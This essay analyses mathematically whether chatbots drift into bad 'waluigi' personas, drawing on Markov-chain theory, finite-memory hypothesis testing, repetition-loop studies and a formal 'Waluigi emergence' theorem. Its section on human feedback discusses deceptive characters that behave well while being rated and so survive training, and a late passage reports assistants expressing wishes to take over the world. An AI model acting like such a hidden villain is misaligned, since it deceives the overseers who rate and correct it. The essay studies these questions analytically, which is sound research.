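Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, objected to the three-token model in a comment under Nardo's *Remarks*. A language model gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The result is never exactly zero, so every token has some chance. "A Waluigi can always switch back to a Luigi," Korbak wrote, and he called the toy model implausible for ruling this out. Nardo replied that a temperature of zero would give exactly absorbing states.

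The reply is correct that temperature zero makes the bad persona permanent, but it makes the good one permanent too, so it doesn't help the case for collapse. At temperature zero, the sampling routine always picks the most probable token. In the three-token model that is F, which has a probability of 99% at the start and more after each F. The model would print F forever unless someone else put a U in its window.

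Pakniyat (2026) applies control theory to language models and proves that at temperature zero, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, every run ends in an exact cycle. There are only finitely many possible context windows, so one must eventually recur, and the same text must then follow it as before. The proof gives no reason to expect the cycle to be a bad one.

Trimming the list of tokens can also reduce some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero at ordinary temperatures. Top-p, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that with any threshold above one half, a token becomes certain exactly when its own probability reaches the threshold. The slight trim that Amazon allows for Claude Fable 5 has a threshold of 99%. In Nardo's model, F has that probability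 from the start, so this trim would make the luigi permanent too.

Without trimming, and at any temperature above zero, Korbak's point leads to a stronger conclusion, that a bad model will eventually produce a whole window of good conduct with probability one. The chance of this from any given window is tiny, but because there are only finitely many possible windows, that chance has a positive minimum. Demski's argument for the inevitable turn uses the same reasoning in the opposite direction.

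*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that a language model whose oldest token drops out of the context window has exactly one stationary distribution, whatever the prompt. In the very long run, neither a good start nor an early lapse would make any difference. The paper cites a blog post by Nardo for a similar idea. Korbak had also asked whether the process is ergodic, which here means that long-run averages don't depend on the starting point, and Nardo answered that in the limit it almost certainly is.

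Zekri and colleagues measured how long this takes in a GPT-like model they trained with two tokens and a three-token window. It settled into its stationary distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but had not done so after a million steps at temperature 0.2. For larger models, they derive an upper bound on the settling time. The bound grows with the length of the window and also depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in as many steps as the window has tokens. For GPT-3, that probability cannot be more than 10^−9628, since the probabilities of all 10^9628 possible windows must add up to one. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until the model has written roughly 10^9628 windows of text. A real model may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

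A little direct evidence suggests that models can get out of the states they enter. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) maps how an agent built on GPT-5 nano moves among 645 words at high temperature. The agent could get from any of 630 words to any other in that group. The remaining 15 were left out because the researchers never used them as starting points, not because the agent got stuck there. However, the states were single words, and a high temperature makes escape easier.

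### Repetitive text as a rival trap

Nardo conceded that a model can get stuck in repetitive text instead, and wrote that waluigis are not the most likely absorbing sets. One commenter expected every long run to end in a "mumble loop" because deletion keeps destroying information. Researchers have studied such loops in detail, so they are the best available example of how a sticky state behaves in a real model.

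Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models and calculated the chance that each model would continue the repetition. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most cases, kept rising slowly. When the models could choose from all possible next tokens, no loop became certain to continue. When top-p sampling limited them to the most likely tokens, which together made up about 90% of the probability, between 71% and 100% of the loops, depending on the model, were certain to continue through the last ten repetitions.

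A loop can ruin an output without being strictly absorbing. Chen and Wang asked for structured text, such as tables and lists, in runs where escape from a loop was always possible. At a temperature of 0.6 and with no trimming, 53 of 360 outputs from one small model and 40 of 360 from another still repeated themselves up to the 3,000-token limit. At temperature 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0.

They also prove that an untrimmed loop can last forever with positive probability only if the chances of escape at successive repetitions add up to a finite total. The previous section gave the same condition for staying good forever. With unlimited memory, each repetition can add to the evidence that the text is a loop, and the chance of escape may shrink fast enough to meet the condition. With a limited window, the evidence stops growing once the window is full, and the chance of escape stays above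 some minimum. The memory limit that Demski blamed for the turn therefore also guarantees that an untrimmed loop eventually ends.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) shows how a rare pattern in training can make a state hard for a model to leave. The researchers trained a model on a simple task in which it sometimes returned to the starting point. Normally the chance of returning stayed roughly constant, however many times the model had already returned. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, that chance rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

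The same thing could happen with characters. Suppose one revealed waluigi in a thousand is stubborn and prints only Bs, while the others print A or B with equal chance. After ten Bs in a row, the two types are about equally probable. After twenty, the stubborn type is about a thousand times more probable, and the chance that the next token is an A is only 1 in 2,100. A few villains in the training text who never reform could therefore make long bad spells much longer. This is a better argument for stickiness than the three-token model, because it doesn't require every waluigi to be stubborn. But if few waluigis are stubborn, long runs of Bs are rare, and the stubborn type's probability still averages its starting value of one in a thousand in the long run.

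Loops are an imperfect analogy for personas. A loop fixes every token, while a rude character can be rude in many different ways and still has to answer the question, so the text could change direction at many more points.

Language models also rarely have to write without end. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, prevented ten open models from ending their stories before 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, the quality of the writing, as judged by another model, fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5. They attribute failures in long texts to small sampling errors, each of which takes the model further from familiar text until it can't recover. When nine models were allowed to stop at any point, at least 90% of their long pieces at temperature 1 stayed coherent and didn't end in a loop. A model that has to write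 forever may well break down, but it could start producing nonsense long before it took on a bad persona.

### From long-run shares to real conversations

For practical purposes we can reduce the chain to two conditions, good and bad, with a slip rate from good to bad and a return rate back again. Over a long run, the model must return about as often as it slips, because it can't slip again until it has returned. So

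good share × slip rate = bad share × return rate

and, since the two shares add up to one,

long-run bad share = slip rate / (slip rate + return rate).

The chance of returning may change during a bad spell, as it does with loops. The formula still works if we define the return rate as one divided by the average length of a bad spell. In the ten-token A/B model, the rates are 1/2050 and 1/2046, which gives a bad share of one half, as before.

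Suppose the slip rate is one in a million (10^−6). With a return rate of 10^−2, a bad spell lasts 100 steps on average and the model is bad 0.01% of the time. With a return rate of 10^−9, a bad spell lasts a billion steps on average and the model is bad 99.9% of the time. A bad act is equally inevitable in both cases. Even if the argument from limited memory is correct, it only shows that the slip rate is above zero, so we can't use it to tell which of these two models we have.

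Most conversations end long before these shares apply. If each reply counts as a step, the chance of at least one slip in a 200-step conversation is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^200 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. Few users would ever see one. But a company that hosted a billion such conversations should expect about 200,000 slips, and some of them could do serious harm.

The return rate makes little difference in conversations of this length. If the model practically never returns, a slip leads to about 100 bad replies on average before the conversation ends, or 20 million across the billion conversations. With a return rate of 10^−2, a slip leads to about 57, or 11 million in total. The two models' long-run shares of bad replies differ by a factor of about 10,000, but the rates their users would see differ by less than a factor of two. The difference is small because each new conversation starts with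 a clean window, which ends the bad persona even if the model would not have returned on its own.

An agent that runs for a very long time gets no such reset. Over a million steps, its chance of slipping at least once is 63%. With a return rate of 10^−2, each slip would spoil about 100 steps, but with a rate of 10^−9, the first slip would probably spoil the rest of the job.

Pakniyat draws a similar distinction for factual errors. If every claim a model makes has at least some fixed chance of being wrong, the probability of making no errors shrinks towards zero as the claims add up, but the final answer may still be right because a later claim can correct an earlier one. Pakniyat adds that such error rates depend on the model, the prompts and the task, not on the architecture alone. The same must be true of slip and return rates. A user's objection or a tool's result can also introduce text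 that the model would almost never have written itself, which could end a bad spell early or start a new one.

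## Applying the theorems on testing hypotheses with bounded memory

Demski attributes the collapse to limited memory, which the small models so far have represented as a window that slides along the text. In 1970, Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover solved a more general problem, in which an observer with limited memory has to work out which of two sources is producing a stream of data. They found exactly how often the observer will be wrong even when using that memory as well as possible. Nobody appears to have published an application of their result to chatbot personas, so we have to build the comparison ourselves from small examples.

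### The lowest achievable error

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) solves a problem in which an observer guesses which of two known sources is producing an endless series of independent observations. The observer's memory has m possible states. After each observation, a fixed rule, which may include a random draw, picks the next state from the current state and the new observation. Each state has a guess assigned to it, and the error is the long-run share of wrong guesses.

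Let g be the largest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. If the two sources have starting probabilities π₀ and π₁, the lowest achievable error is

(2 × √(π₀ π₁ g^(m−1)) − 1) / (g^(m−1) − 1).

When both sources are equally probable at the start, this simplifies to

1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2)).

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. Heads is 1.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and tails is two thirds as probable, so g is 1.5 divided by 2/3, or 2.25. The error with m states is then 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)), which is 0.40 for 2 states, about 0.025 for 10 and about 0.0005 for 20.

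An observer with unlimited memory could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero by watching more flips, but with a finite memory the error eventually stops falling, however many flips follow. Shlomi's ten-token model is a special case of this, where an eleventh A could not lower the waluigi's weight any further.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), outlines the proof. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time the memory spends there under one source divided by the share it spends there under the other. A state is informative if its ratio is far from 1. With the states ordered by this ratio, it can grow by a factor of at most g from one state to the next, because g is the widest gap in evidence between any two observations. Across all m states it can grow by a factor of at most g^(m−1), which limits how well any rule can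 tell the sources apart.

A small memory can be worthless if one source is much more probable at the start. Suppose only one coin in a million has the 0.4 chance. The first formula applies only if g^(m−1) is at least as large as the starting odds, which are 999,999 to 1 here, so the memory needs at least 19 states. With 18 or fewer states, no rule does better than ignoring the flips and always guessing 0.6.

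### Resting in the extreme states

The machines that approach this limit are simple, but a plain counter does not come close to it. For the coin, such a counter has ten states, numbered 1 to 10. It moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and it guesses that the probability of heads is 0.6 in the top half and 0.4 in the bottom half. It is wrong 11.6% of the time, while the theorem allows an error rate as low as 2.5%.

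Hellman and Cover improved it by making the two end states harder to leave. When tails comes up in the top state, or heads in the bottom state, the memory moves only with a small probability. With an exit probability of 1 in 100, the error falls to 2.8%. The error approaches 2.5% as the exit probability shrinks but never reaches it, so no single machine is best. With more than two kinds of observation, these machines move only on the strongest evidence for each side and ignore the rest.

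The exit probability should be small but not zero. If it were zero, the end states would be absorbing, and the memory would stay forever in whichever one it reached first. A 19-state machine that starts in the middle and never leaves an end state has an error of 2.5%, no better than a ten-state machine with rare exits. With rare exits, a 19-state machine can get its error down to 0.07%.

The slip and return rates from the previous section explain why rare exits work. Suppose the real coin is the 0.6 one, and call the exit probability d. The ten-state machine passes from the right end to the wrong end at a rate of about 0.0053d per flip, and returns at about 0.205d. The long-run share of time at the wrong end is therefore 0.0053/(0.0053 + 0.205), or 2.5%, because d cancels out. Once d is small, it hardly affects the share of time the machine is wrong, but it determines how long each mistake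 lasts. With d at 1 in 100, a spell at the wrong end lasts about 490 flips. With d at one in a million, it lasts about 4.9 million.

A memory can be nearly as accurate as its size permits and still store a wrong conclusion for millions of observations in a row. So if a chatbot stays in a bad persona for a long time, that is poor evidence that the persona is absorbing, meaning impossible to leave.

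The economist Andrea Wilson used the same mathematics to explain human biases. In Wilson's 2003 paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, a person receives signals about the state of the world and must act on them at an unknown, probably distant time. With three or more memory states, the best strategy is to ignore nearly all new information after reaching an extreme state. Someone with three states who starts in the middle reaches an extreme after one signal, so first impressions appear to count for far too much.

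People with different starting points can also move further apart on the same evidence. In Wilson's example, two people with four memory states each receive one low signal and then two high ones. The person who starts in state 2 drops to state 1 and will probably stay there. The person who starts in state 3 drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Wilson also shows that a rule that never leaves the extreme states performs as badly as having half the memory, which agrees with the 19-state example.

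### Rules without randomness and rules with a clock

Near-optimal machines need a source of randomness to make their exits rare. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that, for any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does barely better than tossing a coin, while a randomized machine with just two states is almost always right.

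Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, counted memory in bits instead of states, which makes the disadvantage of deterministic rules look less serious. For any given problem, a deterministic rule needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match the best randomized rule, however large the memory is. With the 0.6 and 0.4 coins, the plain counter needs 18 states to match the ten-state randomized limit, a difference of less than one bit.

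The fixed number can be large for other coins. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) proves a limit on how fast a deterministic machine's error can fall as its memory grows. If the chance of heads is either 0.9999 or 0.25, each extra state divides the error of the best randomized machines by about 173. The limit implies that, once the memory is large, each extra state divides a deterministic machine's error by at most about 3.3 on average. This is because a deterministic machine cannot make a move rarer than the observation that triggers it.

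A chatbot at an ordinary temperature has plenty of randomness, because it draws each token at random and that token then becomes part of its memory. At temperature zero it adds no randomness, although a user's messages can still vary.

The theorem also requires the rule to stay the same over time. If the rule may change, the error floor disappears. Cover had already shown in 1969 that four states are enough to bring the error down to zero, and a later researcher reduced this to three. Berg and colleagues explain the four-state method in their survey. One bit stores the current guess, and another records whether the current run of identical flips is still unbroken. The observer alternates between testing for a run of heads and testing for a run of tails, changes the guess only when a test succeeds, and slowly makes the tests harder.

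For our coins, the i-th test of each kind could require a run of about log₂ i flips. The 0.6 coin then passes the i-th heads test with probability about 1/i^0.74 and the i-th tails test with probability about 1/i^1.32. The first series has an infinite sum and the second a finite one, so the heads test succeeds infinitely often, the tails test succeeds only finitely many times, and the guess is eventually right and stays right. Whether a model with unlimited memory could stay good forever depended on a similar sum.

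But the observer must know which test comes next, which requires a clock, and a clock that runs forever needs unlimited memory. For this reason, Berg and colleagues exclude such rules from most of their survey. Over a finite period, however, a clock needs little memory. Seven digits are enough to number ten million replies, and the software around a chatbot could easily put that number in the context window, though the model might not make good use of it.

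### Lopsided evidence

Nardo's argument relies on bad acts being much stronger evidence than good ones, which helps an observer with a small memory. In the earlier example of the polite and rude characters, the likelihood ratios of 200 to 1 and 1.25 to 1 make g about 250, compared with 2.25 for the coins. If the two characters are equally probable at the start, two states reduce the error to 6%, three to 0.4%, and ten to less than two in a hundred billion.

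The best two-state machine for this case moves to "rude" after any insult and has about a 1 in 63 chance of moving back after each civil reply, so moving back takes about 63 civil replies on average. Never moving back would be worse, because even the polite character insults someone once in a thousand replies.

In Hebbar's A/B model, luigi never prints a B, so a single B rules out luigi and g is infinite. Two memory states are then enough for zero error. One means "no B so far" and the other means "B seen". The memory moves from the first to the second at the first B and stays there. This absorbing state does no harm here, because no later observation could overturn the conclusion.

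In problems between these cases, the likelihood ratio is semi-bounded, meaning that evidence for one source can be arbitrarily strong, though never conclusive, while the strength of evidence for the other is limited. *Finite-memory hypothesis testing with semi-bounded likelihood ratio* (1997) shows that two states can still be enough, but the guarantee depends on which source is the real one. For one source, the guess eventually becomes right and stays right with probability one. For the other, the probability of a wrong guess shrinks to zero, but wrong guesses may keep occurring, more and more rarely.

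### Evidence that the model writes itself

All these results assume that the observer's data come from an outside source, such as a coin whose bias is fixed before the first flip and doesn't depend on what the observer concludes. A guess is wrong if it doesn't match the coin's actual bias. When a language model continues its own text, there is no such independent source. If it writes an insult, it does so partly because it already gave some weight to the rude character, and the insult then raises that weight.

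Sampling is equivalent to choosing one character at the start only when memory is unlimited. The difference then disappears, because the chosen character corresponds to the coin.

If we disconnect the coin from the ten-state machine, the machine can draw its own next flip in each state from a mixture of the two coins, weighted by how often each coin would have put the machine in that state. In the top state, the 0.6 coin has a weight of 97.5%, so the next flip has a 59.5% chance of being heads. The machine reached the wrong conclusion 2.5% of the time with a real coin, but on its own output it favours each coin half the time. If the exit probability is 1 in 100, it moves from one end to the other about once every 4,000 flips.

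Neither half is an error, because there is no coin to be wrong about. The half is the starting weight, as it was for the ten-token A/B window. The same result holds for any rule for updating a finite memory, as long as each state has the correct weights and the memory can move from any state to any other. So the theorem's error rate does not measure how much of the time a chatbot will present a bad persona.

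Two extensions of the theorem come closer to a feedback loop. One is in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970), where an observer tries to toss the better of two coins as often as possible, knowing the two biases but not which coin has which. If the chances of heads are 0.9 and 0.8, the best ten-state rule picks the better coin 99.8% of the time. If they are 0.501 and 0.5, even the best 500-state rule does so only about 73% of the time. The contents of the memory now affect what the observer sees next, but they don't change either coin's bias.

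*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) considers an adversary who knows every past observation and every past state of the memory, and who picks the distribution of each new observation from a permitted set. If the adversary can set the first coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and the second coin's anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the lowest achievable error is the same as if the chances were always 0.6 and 0.4. For permitted sets in general, an observer with one extra memory state can do at least as well against the adversary as the theoretical limit for the original number of states.

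So the theorem holds even when the evidence depends on the observer's own past, but it requires the set that the observations come from to be fixed in advance. A chatbot's character does not meet this requirement if it can change with the text. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) describes a tendency of language models to act on personas consistent with the behaviour shown in their context. This tendency reinforces a good persona as well as a bad one.

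### Deciding and sampling

The theorem is also about the accuracy of guesses, and a guess doesn't show how confident the observer is. An observer who puts luigi at 51% makes the same guess as one who puts luigi at 99.9999%. A language model that samples at temperature 1 behaves differently in the two cases, because each character influences its output in proportion to that character's weight.

This difference explains the A/B model, in which two memory states are enough for a perfect record of guesses. Shlomi's version has a window with 1,024 possible contents, yet it is certain to print a B eventually, because it samples and still gives the less probable character a 1 in 1,025 chance. If it acted as the more probable character at every step, it would print As forever, even though it would still forget everything outside the same window.

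Lowering the temperature moves a model from sampling towards always picking the most probable token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens. In Shlomi's model, the chance of a B after ten As would fall from 1 in 2,050 to about 1 in 4.2 million, and the average wait for one would rise by the same factor. But temperature acts on tokens, not characters, so a bad character whose next few words are all fairly probable would lose much less of its influence.

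A bound in the theorem's proof does apply to sampling. The ratio between states can grow by at most g^(m−1) in total, so no memory state can shift the odds between two characters from their starting value by more than that factor. If g is finite, some doubt always remains, and a model that samples from those odds will eventually misbehave again. Demski's floor therefore exists for every finite memory updated by a fixed rule, not just for sliding windows.

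By the same formula, that floor could be very low. Twenty bits of memory have about a million states. Even if each piece of evidence is as weak as a flip of our coins, a million well-used states could in principle bring the odds of the bad character down to about 1 in 10^369,000. A modern context window holds far more than twenty bits. If a model's odds of the bad character stay high enough to matter, the size of its memory in bits is not the cause, and we have to look at how the model uses that memory.

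### A window is an inefficient memory

A sliding window is a finite memory with a fixed rule, so the theorem covers it. Its rule is unusual in that it stores the most recent observations in order and discards everything older. Berg and colleagues consider storing raw observations as a first attempt at the problem and say it "wastes a tremendous amount of memory".

We can work out how much it wastes for the 0.6 and 0.4 coins. The best guess from a window is whichever side has come up more often in it, with ties broken at random. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of freely used states that could do at least as well.

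| Flips in the window | Possible contents | Error | Free states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 27% | 4 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.2% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 8 × 10^−11 | 59 |

About 20 flips in a long window are as useful as one free state. The window records the order of the flips, which is irrelevant here, and an old flip has no effect once it leaves the window. A counter doesn't record individual flips, but its state depends on the whole history.

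An inefficient memory may still be easier to learn to use. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP*, trained two kinds of agent on a version of the two-coin problem. One kind could move freely among memory states, and the other could look back at its last few actions and rewards. The agents that could look back learned faster and performed better. The theorem describes what the best rule could achieve, which may be far from what training produces.

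A language model's window also differs from a window of coin flips because the model writes much of what goes into it. The model could keep a running note, such as "4,000 replies so far, all polite", and repeat it before the old copy dropped out of the window. The window would then work more like a counter than a list of recent flips. Compaction can have a similar effect. In an ordinary chat, though, nothing in particular prompts a model to write such notes about its own politeness.

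### Whether repeated evidence keeps adding up

So far we have assumed that the model fully uses everything in its window, but in the coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues, older flips lost their influence while still inside it. A 2026 theorem gives another reason a longer window may not help, at least when the text in it is repetitive.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that when a prompt contains a question followed by repeated copies of the same assertion, the model's next-token probabilities converge to fixed values as the number of copies increases. These values depend on the model and the question, so the model switches to the asserted answer after a few repetitions on some questions, only after many on others, and never on the rest. If the model treated each copy as fresh evidence, its preference for the asserted answer would instead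 grow without limit.

The cause is attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier text. Attention computes a weighted average over earlier positions, and once that average consists almost entirely of identical copies, one more copy barely changes it. The proof assumes an infinite context window, so forgetting does not cause the limit.

Hu and colleagues then tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After 1,000 copies, at least 87% of the layers in every model had settled to within a 10% tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, the figure ranged from 34% to 95%, so the process was not complete. They could also predict from the models' internal activity whether an answer would flip. Their predictions were right in 80% to 86% of cases on average, depending on the number of copies and the type of flip (wrong to right, right to wrong, or one wrong answer to another).

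If good conduct behaved like the repeated assertion, each civil reply would add less evidence for the good character than the one before, and the chance of a bad reply would level off above zero even in an infinite window. If the odds levelled off at 22,000 to 1 against a bad reply, one would be certain to come eventually, after about 22,000 replies on average. In Hebbar's calculation, half of all runs stay good forever when memory is unlimited, but here none would.

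The theorem's assumptions imply a floor of this kind for any text, repetitive or not. They include a fixed bound on the size of the model's internal numbers, however long the input is. The scores the model gives to tokens are therefore bounded too, and softmax turns bounded scores into probabilities that can't fall below some positive minimum. Korbak had pointed out that no token ever has a probability of exactly zero. Bounded scores also prevent a given token's probability from shrinking towards zero, unless the sampling routine trims it. Without trimming, almost any realistic model is certain to commit a bad act in an endless run, whatever the length of its window. The minimum could be so small that nobody would ever see the act happen.

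However, the comparison between assertions and conduct is loose. A sensible reader would also stop updating on copies of one sentence, since a thousand copies are hardly better evidence than one, but a thousand civil replies to different questions are much better evidence. Hu and colleagues note that earlier work on how a model's predictions converge as evidence accumulates concerns prompts with many independent examples and doesn't directly describe their case of one repeated assertion.

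Varied evidence can have a strong effect on a persona. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers, in the context of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. After about ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve, with little effect at first and then a rapid switch, as we would expect if evidence for a character were adding up. The researchers supplied the facts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would produce such evidence on its own.

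## Asking whether drift leads to bad characters in particular

A limited window makes a model move between characters, but it doesn't favor the bad ones. In the A/B model, luigi always prints A and waluigi prints A or B, and we know that B is bad only from the characters' names. Suppose instead that A is a rude remark and B is a kind one. The character who prints only As is now thoroughly unpleasant, and the one who prints both is a kind person with a gruff manner. After ten rude remarks, the model with the ten-token window still gives a kind remark a 1 in 2,050 chance, so a kind remark is certain to come eventually, by the same calculation that made a bad act inevitable.

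Nardo thought a limited window favours characters that a short text can establish. A single line can reveal that a character is a traitor but can't prove that one is loyal. But that line eventually drops out of the window, and in any mixture of characters with fixed habits, each character's long-run average weight equals its starting weight. A tendency towards bad characters therefore has to come from training, which could have given them a high starting weight or taught the model to predict that good characters turn bad more often than bad ones turn good.

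### Rules, opposites and hidden villains

Nardo's post gives three reasons to expect such a tendency. One is that a rule suggests someone will break it. If a forum has a banner forbidding talk of pink elephants, a reader will expect more talk of them there than elsewhere, and a model trained on forums will predict more of it too. Similarly, a prompt that forbids a chatbot to discuss its feelings suggests that the chatbot may have feelings to hide.

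This may be right, but the effect can be large and still leave rule-breaking rare. Suppose pink elephants come up in one thread in a million on an ordinary forum and one in a hundred on the forum with the banner. The banner then makes the topic 10,000 times more likely, but 99% of threads still obey it. The argument also concerns only the weight rule-breakers have at the start. It gives no reason for that weight to grow as a conversation gets longer.

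Nardo's next reason is that once you have described a character, describing its opposite takes little extra information. Say a character has 20 traits, each picked from a list of 1,000 and either present or reversed. Picking the traits takes about 200 bits of information, and setting their directions takes another 20. Describing "the same character with everything reversed" takes only about one more bit. A prompt that carefully describes a luigi therefore already contains most of the information needed to describe a waluigi.

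However, reversing a character twice gives back the original, so a luigi is as easy to describe from its waluigi as the waluigi is from the luigi. If this ease of description moved a model from good to bad, it would move it back equally well. The argument is also weaker for simple traits. A model trained on the internet can already imitate rude people, so a prompt asking for politeness hardly makes rudeness easier to elicit. Many characters also have no single clear opposite. The reverse of a patient chess tutor could be an impatient tutor, a tutor who teaches losing moves on purpose, or someone who hates chess.

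The remaining reason is that stories are full of villains who pretend to be good until the plot exposes them. This reason does concern change over time, so it could explain why drift would lead to bad characters in particular. Zachary Witten, a commenter, replied that good characters also pretend to be bad. An undercover police officer may spend most of a film behaving like a gangster. Another commenter pointed out that authors redeem villains, reveal that an apparent enemy was acting under orders all along, or wake the hero from a dream. This commenter thought it isn't obvious, from a purely narrative point of view, that things end up with the waluigi.

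By the formula, the long-run bad share depends on how often the model has learned to expect false heroes to be exposed and villains to be redeemed. If it has learned that exposures are twice as common per page as redemptions, it will be bad two thirds of the time in the long run, or one third if redemptions are twice as common. Nobody in the thread had counted how often each happens in stories. Many stories probably also end soon after the villain's exposure, so a model would learn little from them about what an exposed villain does over the next thousand pages.

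### Whether human feedback makes it worse

Developers adjust a model's weights further after it has learned from stories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Nardo argued that this can't remove a deceptive waluigi, because such a character behaves well while someone is rating it. Nardo also suggested that the training might make chatbots worse, a claim that the commenter cfoster0 criticized.

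An example with invented numbers shows how the two claims differ. The luigi starts with a weight of 90%, openly bad characters with 9% and a deceptive waluigi with 1%. If training eliminates the openly bad characters but doesn't distinguish between the other two, the luigi ends up with 98.9% and the deceptive waluigi with 1.1%. Nardo is right that the deceptive character survives, and its weight rises slightly, but the total weight of bad characters falls from 10% to 1.1%. Another commenter made a similar point without numbers, saying that asking for helpfulness mainly produces more helpfulness but also raises the weight of whatever harmful things usually look harmless.

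Training would make matters worse overall only if raters preferred the deceptive character to the sincere one. They might, because a deceptive character can always say what the rater wants to hear, while a sincere one sometimes has to give an unwelcome answer. But this preference is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the waluigi's ability to hide.

### A formal model of the effect

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that they call "Waluigi emergence". They represent each character as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next tokens, and combine the characters by multiplication:

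P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × …

The exponents β are the characters' weights and add up to one. Nardo's formula adds the characters' probabilities instead of multiplying them. With the polite and rude characters from the first section, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, an insult has a probability of 2.1% under addition but 0.17% under multiplication, because one character's very low probability can bring the product close to zero. Multiplication fits the last step of a language model well, since adding scores before a softmax amounts to multiplying probabilities.

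Now suppose that training or a prompt raises the luigi's weight, while the model's overall output stays close to what it was. Something has to offset the luigi's extra influence. Call a character an opponent if its log-probabilities tend to be low where the luigi's are high, and an ally or neutral otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is

influence gained by opponents ≥ δ‖v‖² − (ε + r)‖v‖ − influence lost by allies.

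Here δ is the luigi's gain in weight, v is the luigi's log-probabilities measured from their average, and ‖v‖ is the size of v. ε is the largest permitted change in the model's own log-probabilities, and r is an error term that becomes negligible when the changes are small. If the right-hand side is positive, at least one opponent must gain weight.

A small example shows how much the result depends on ε. If the luigi favors a civil reply over a rude one by 100 to 1, the waluigi favors the rude reply equally strongly, and a neutral character has no preference, the luigi's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

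| Case | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Odds of a civil reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 to 1 |
| The neutral character loses weight | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16 to 1 |
| The waluigi loses weight | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 25 to 1 |
| The output has to stay the same | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 to 1 |

The waluigi gains weight only in the last row, where we don't let the model become any more civil. But a developer who trains a model to be civil wants its output to change. Lee and colleagues justify their limit by noting, correctly, that fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Such a penalty still allows some change, though, and the guarantee no longer holds once ε reaches δ‖v‖, roughly the change that the luigi's extra weight would cause by itself.

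They also state a special case in which the waluigi is the only opponent and no other character loses weight. The waluigi can't gain weight in this case, because the weights must add up to one and the luigi's gain must therefore come from the waluigi. The general inequality doesn't have this problem, because both can gain weight from a neutral character, as in the last row of the table.

The theorem describes a single step of the model. It includes no conversation or memory limit, and the weights don't change by Bayes's rule as text accumulates, so it doesn't show whether a model slips into a bad persona over time or ever comes back. Another theorem by Lee and colleagues shows that any distribution over outcomes can be split into any number of characters, so the breakdown isn't unique, which is an old difficulty. They accept that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components that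 may not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

Their final result is that bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone, for the same small permitted change to the model. This result is also about first-order changes in the mathematical model, and they did not test it on a real language model.

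### Learning what an assistant is like

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in the 2023 thread that the collapse either wasn't real or would mostly disappear with training on more conversations with helpful AI assistants. Early models were trained on few such conversations, so their version of an assistant borrowed from people and from fiction. Kulveit expected that to change if the training text contained an assistant who never really turned into a waluigi and who corrected small lapses. The model would then learn that assistants are a separate kind of character to which the usual plots don't apply.

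This proposal would change both of the rates that determine the long-run bad share. Examples of an assistant who never turns bad would lower the slip rate, and examples of one who recovers from a lapse would raise the return rate. The second kind may be more valuable. A model trained only on perfect assistants has no example of what an assistant does after insulting someone, and might treat the insult as evidence that the character isn't an assistant at all.

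Kulveit added that the training text now also contained Sydney, which was annoying from this point of view. Marks and colleagues have the same worry about fiction. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips, and they recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. Some evidence supports this recommendation. According to their survey, Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI behavior to the pre-training text and then trained the model as an assistant. Descriptions of bad AIs made the finished assistant worse, and descriptions of good ones made it better.

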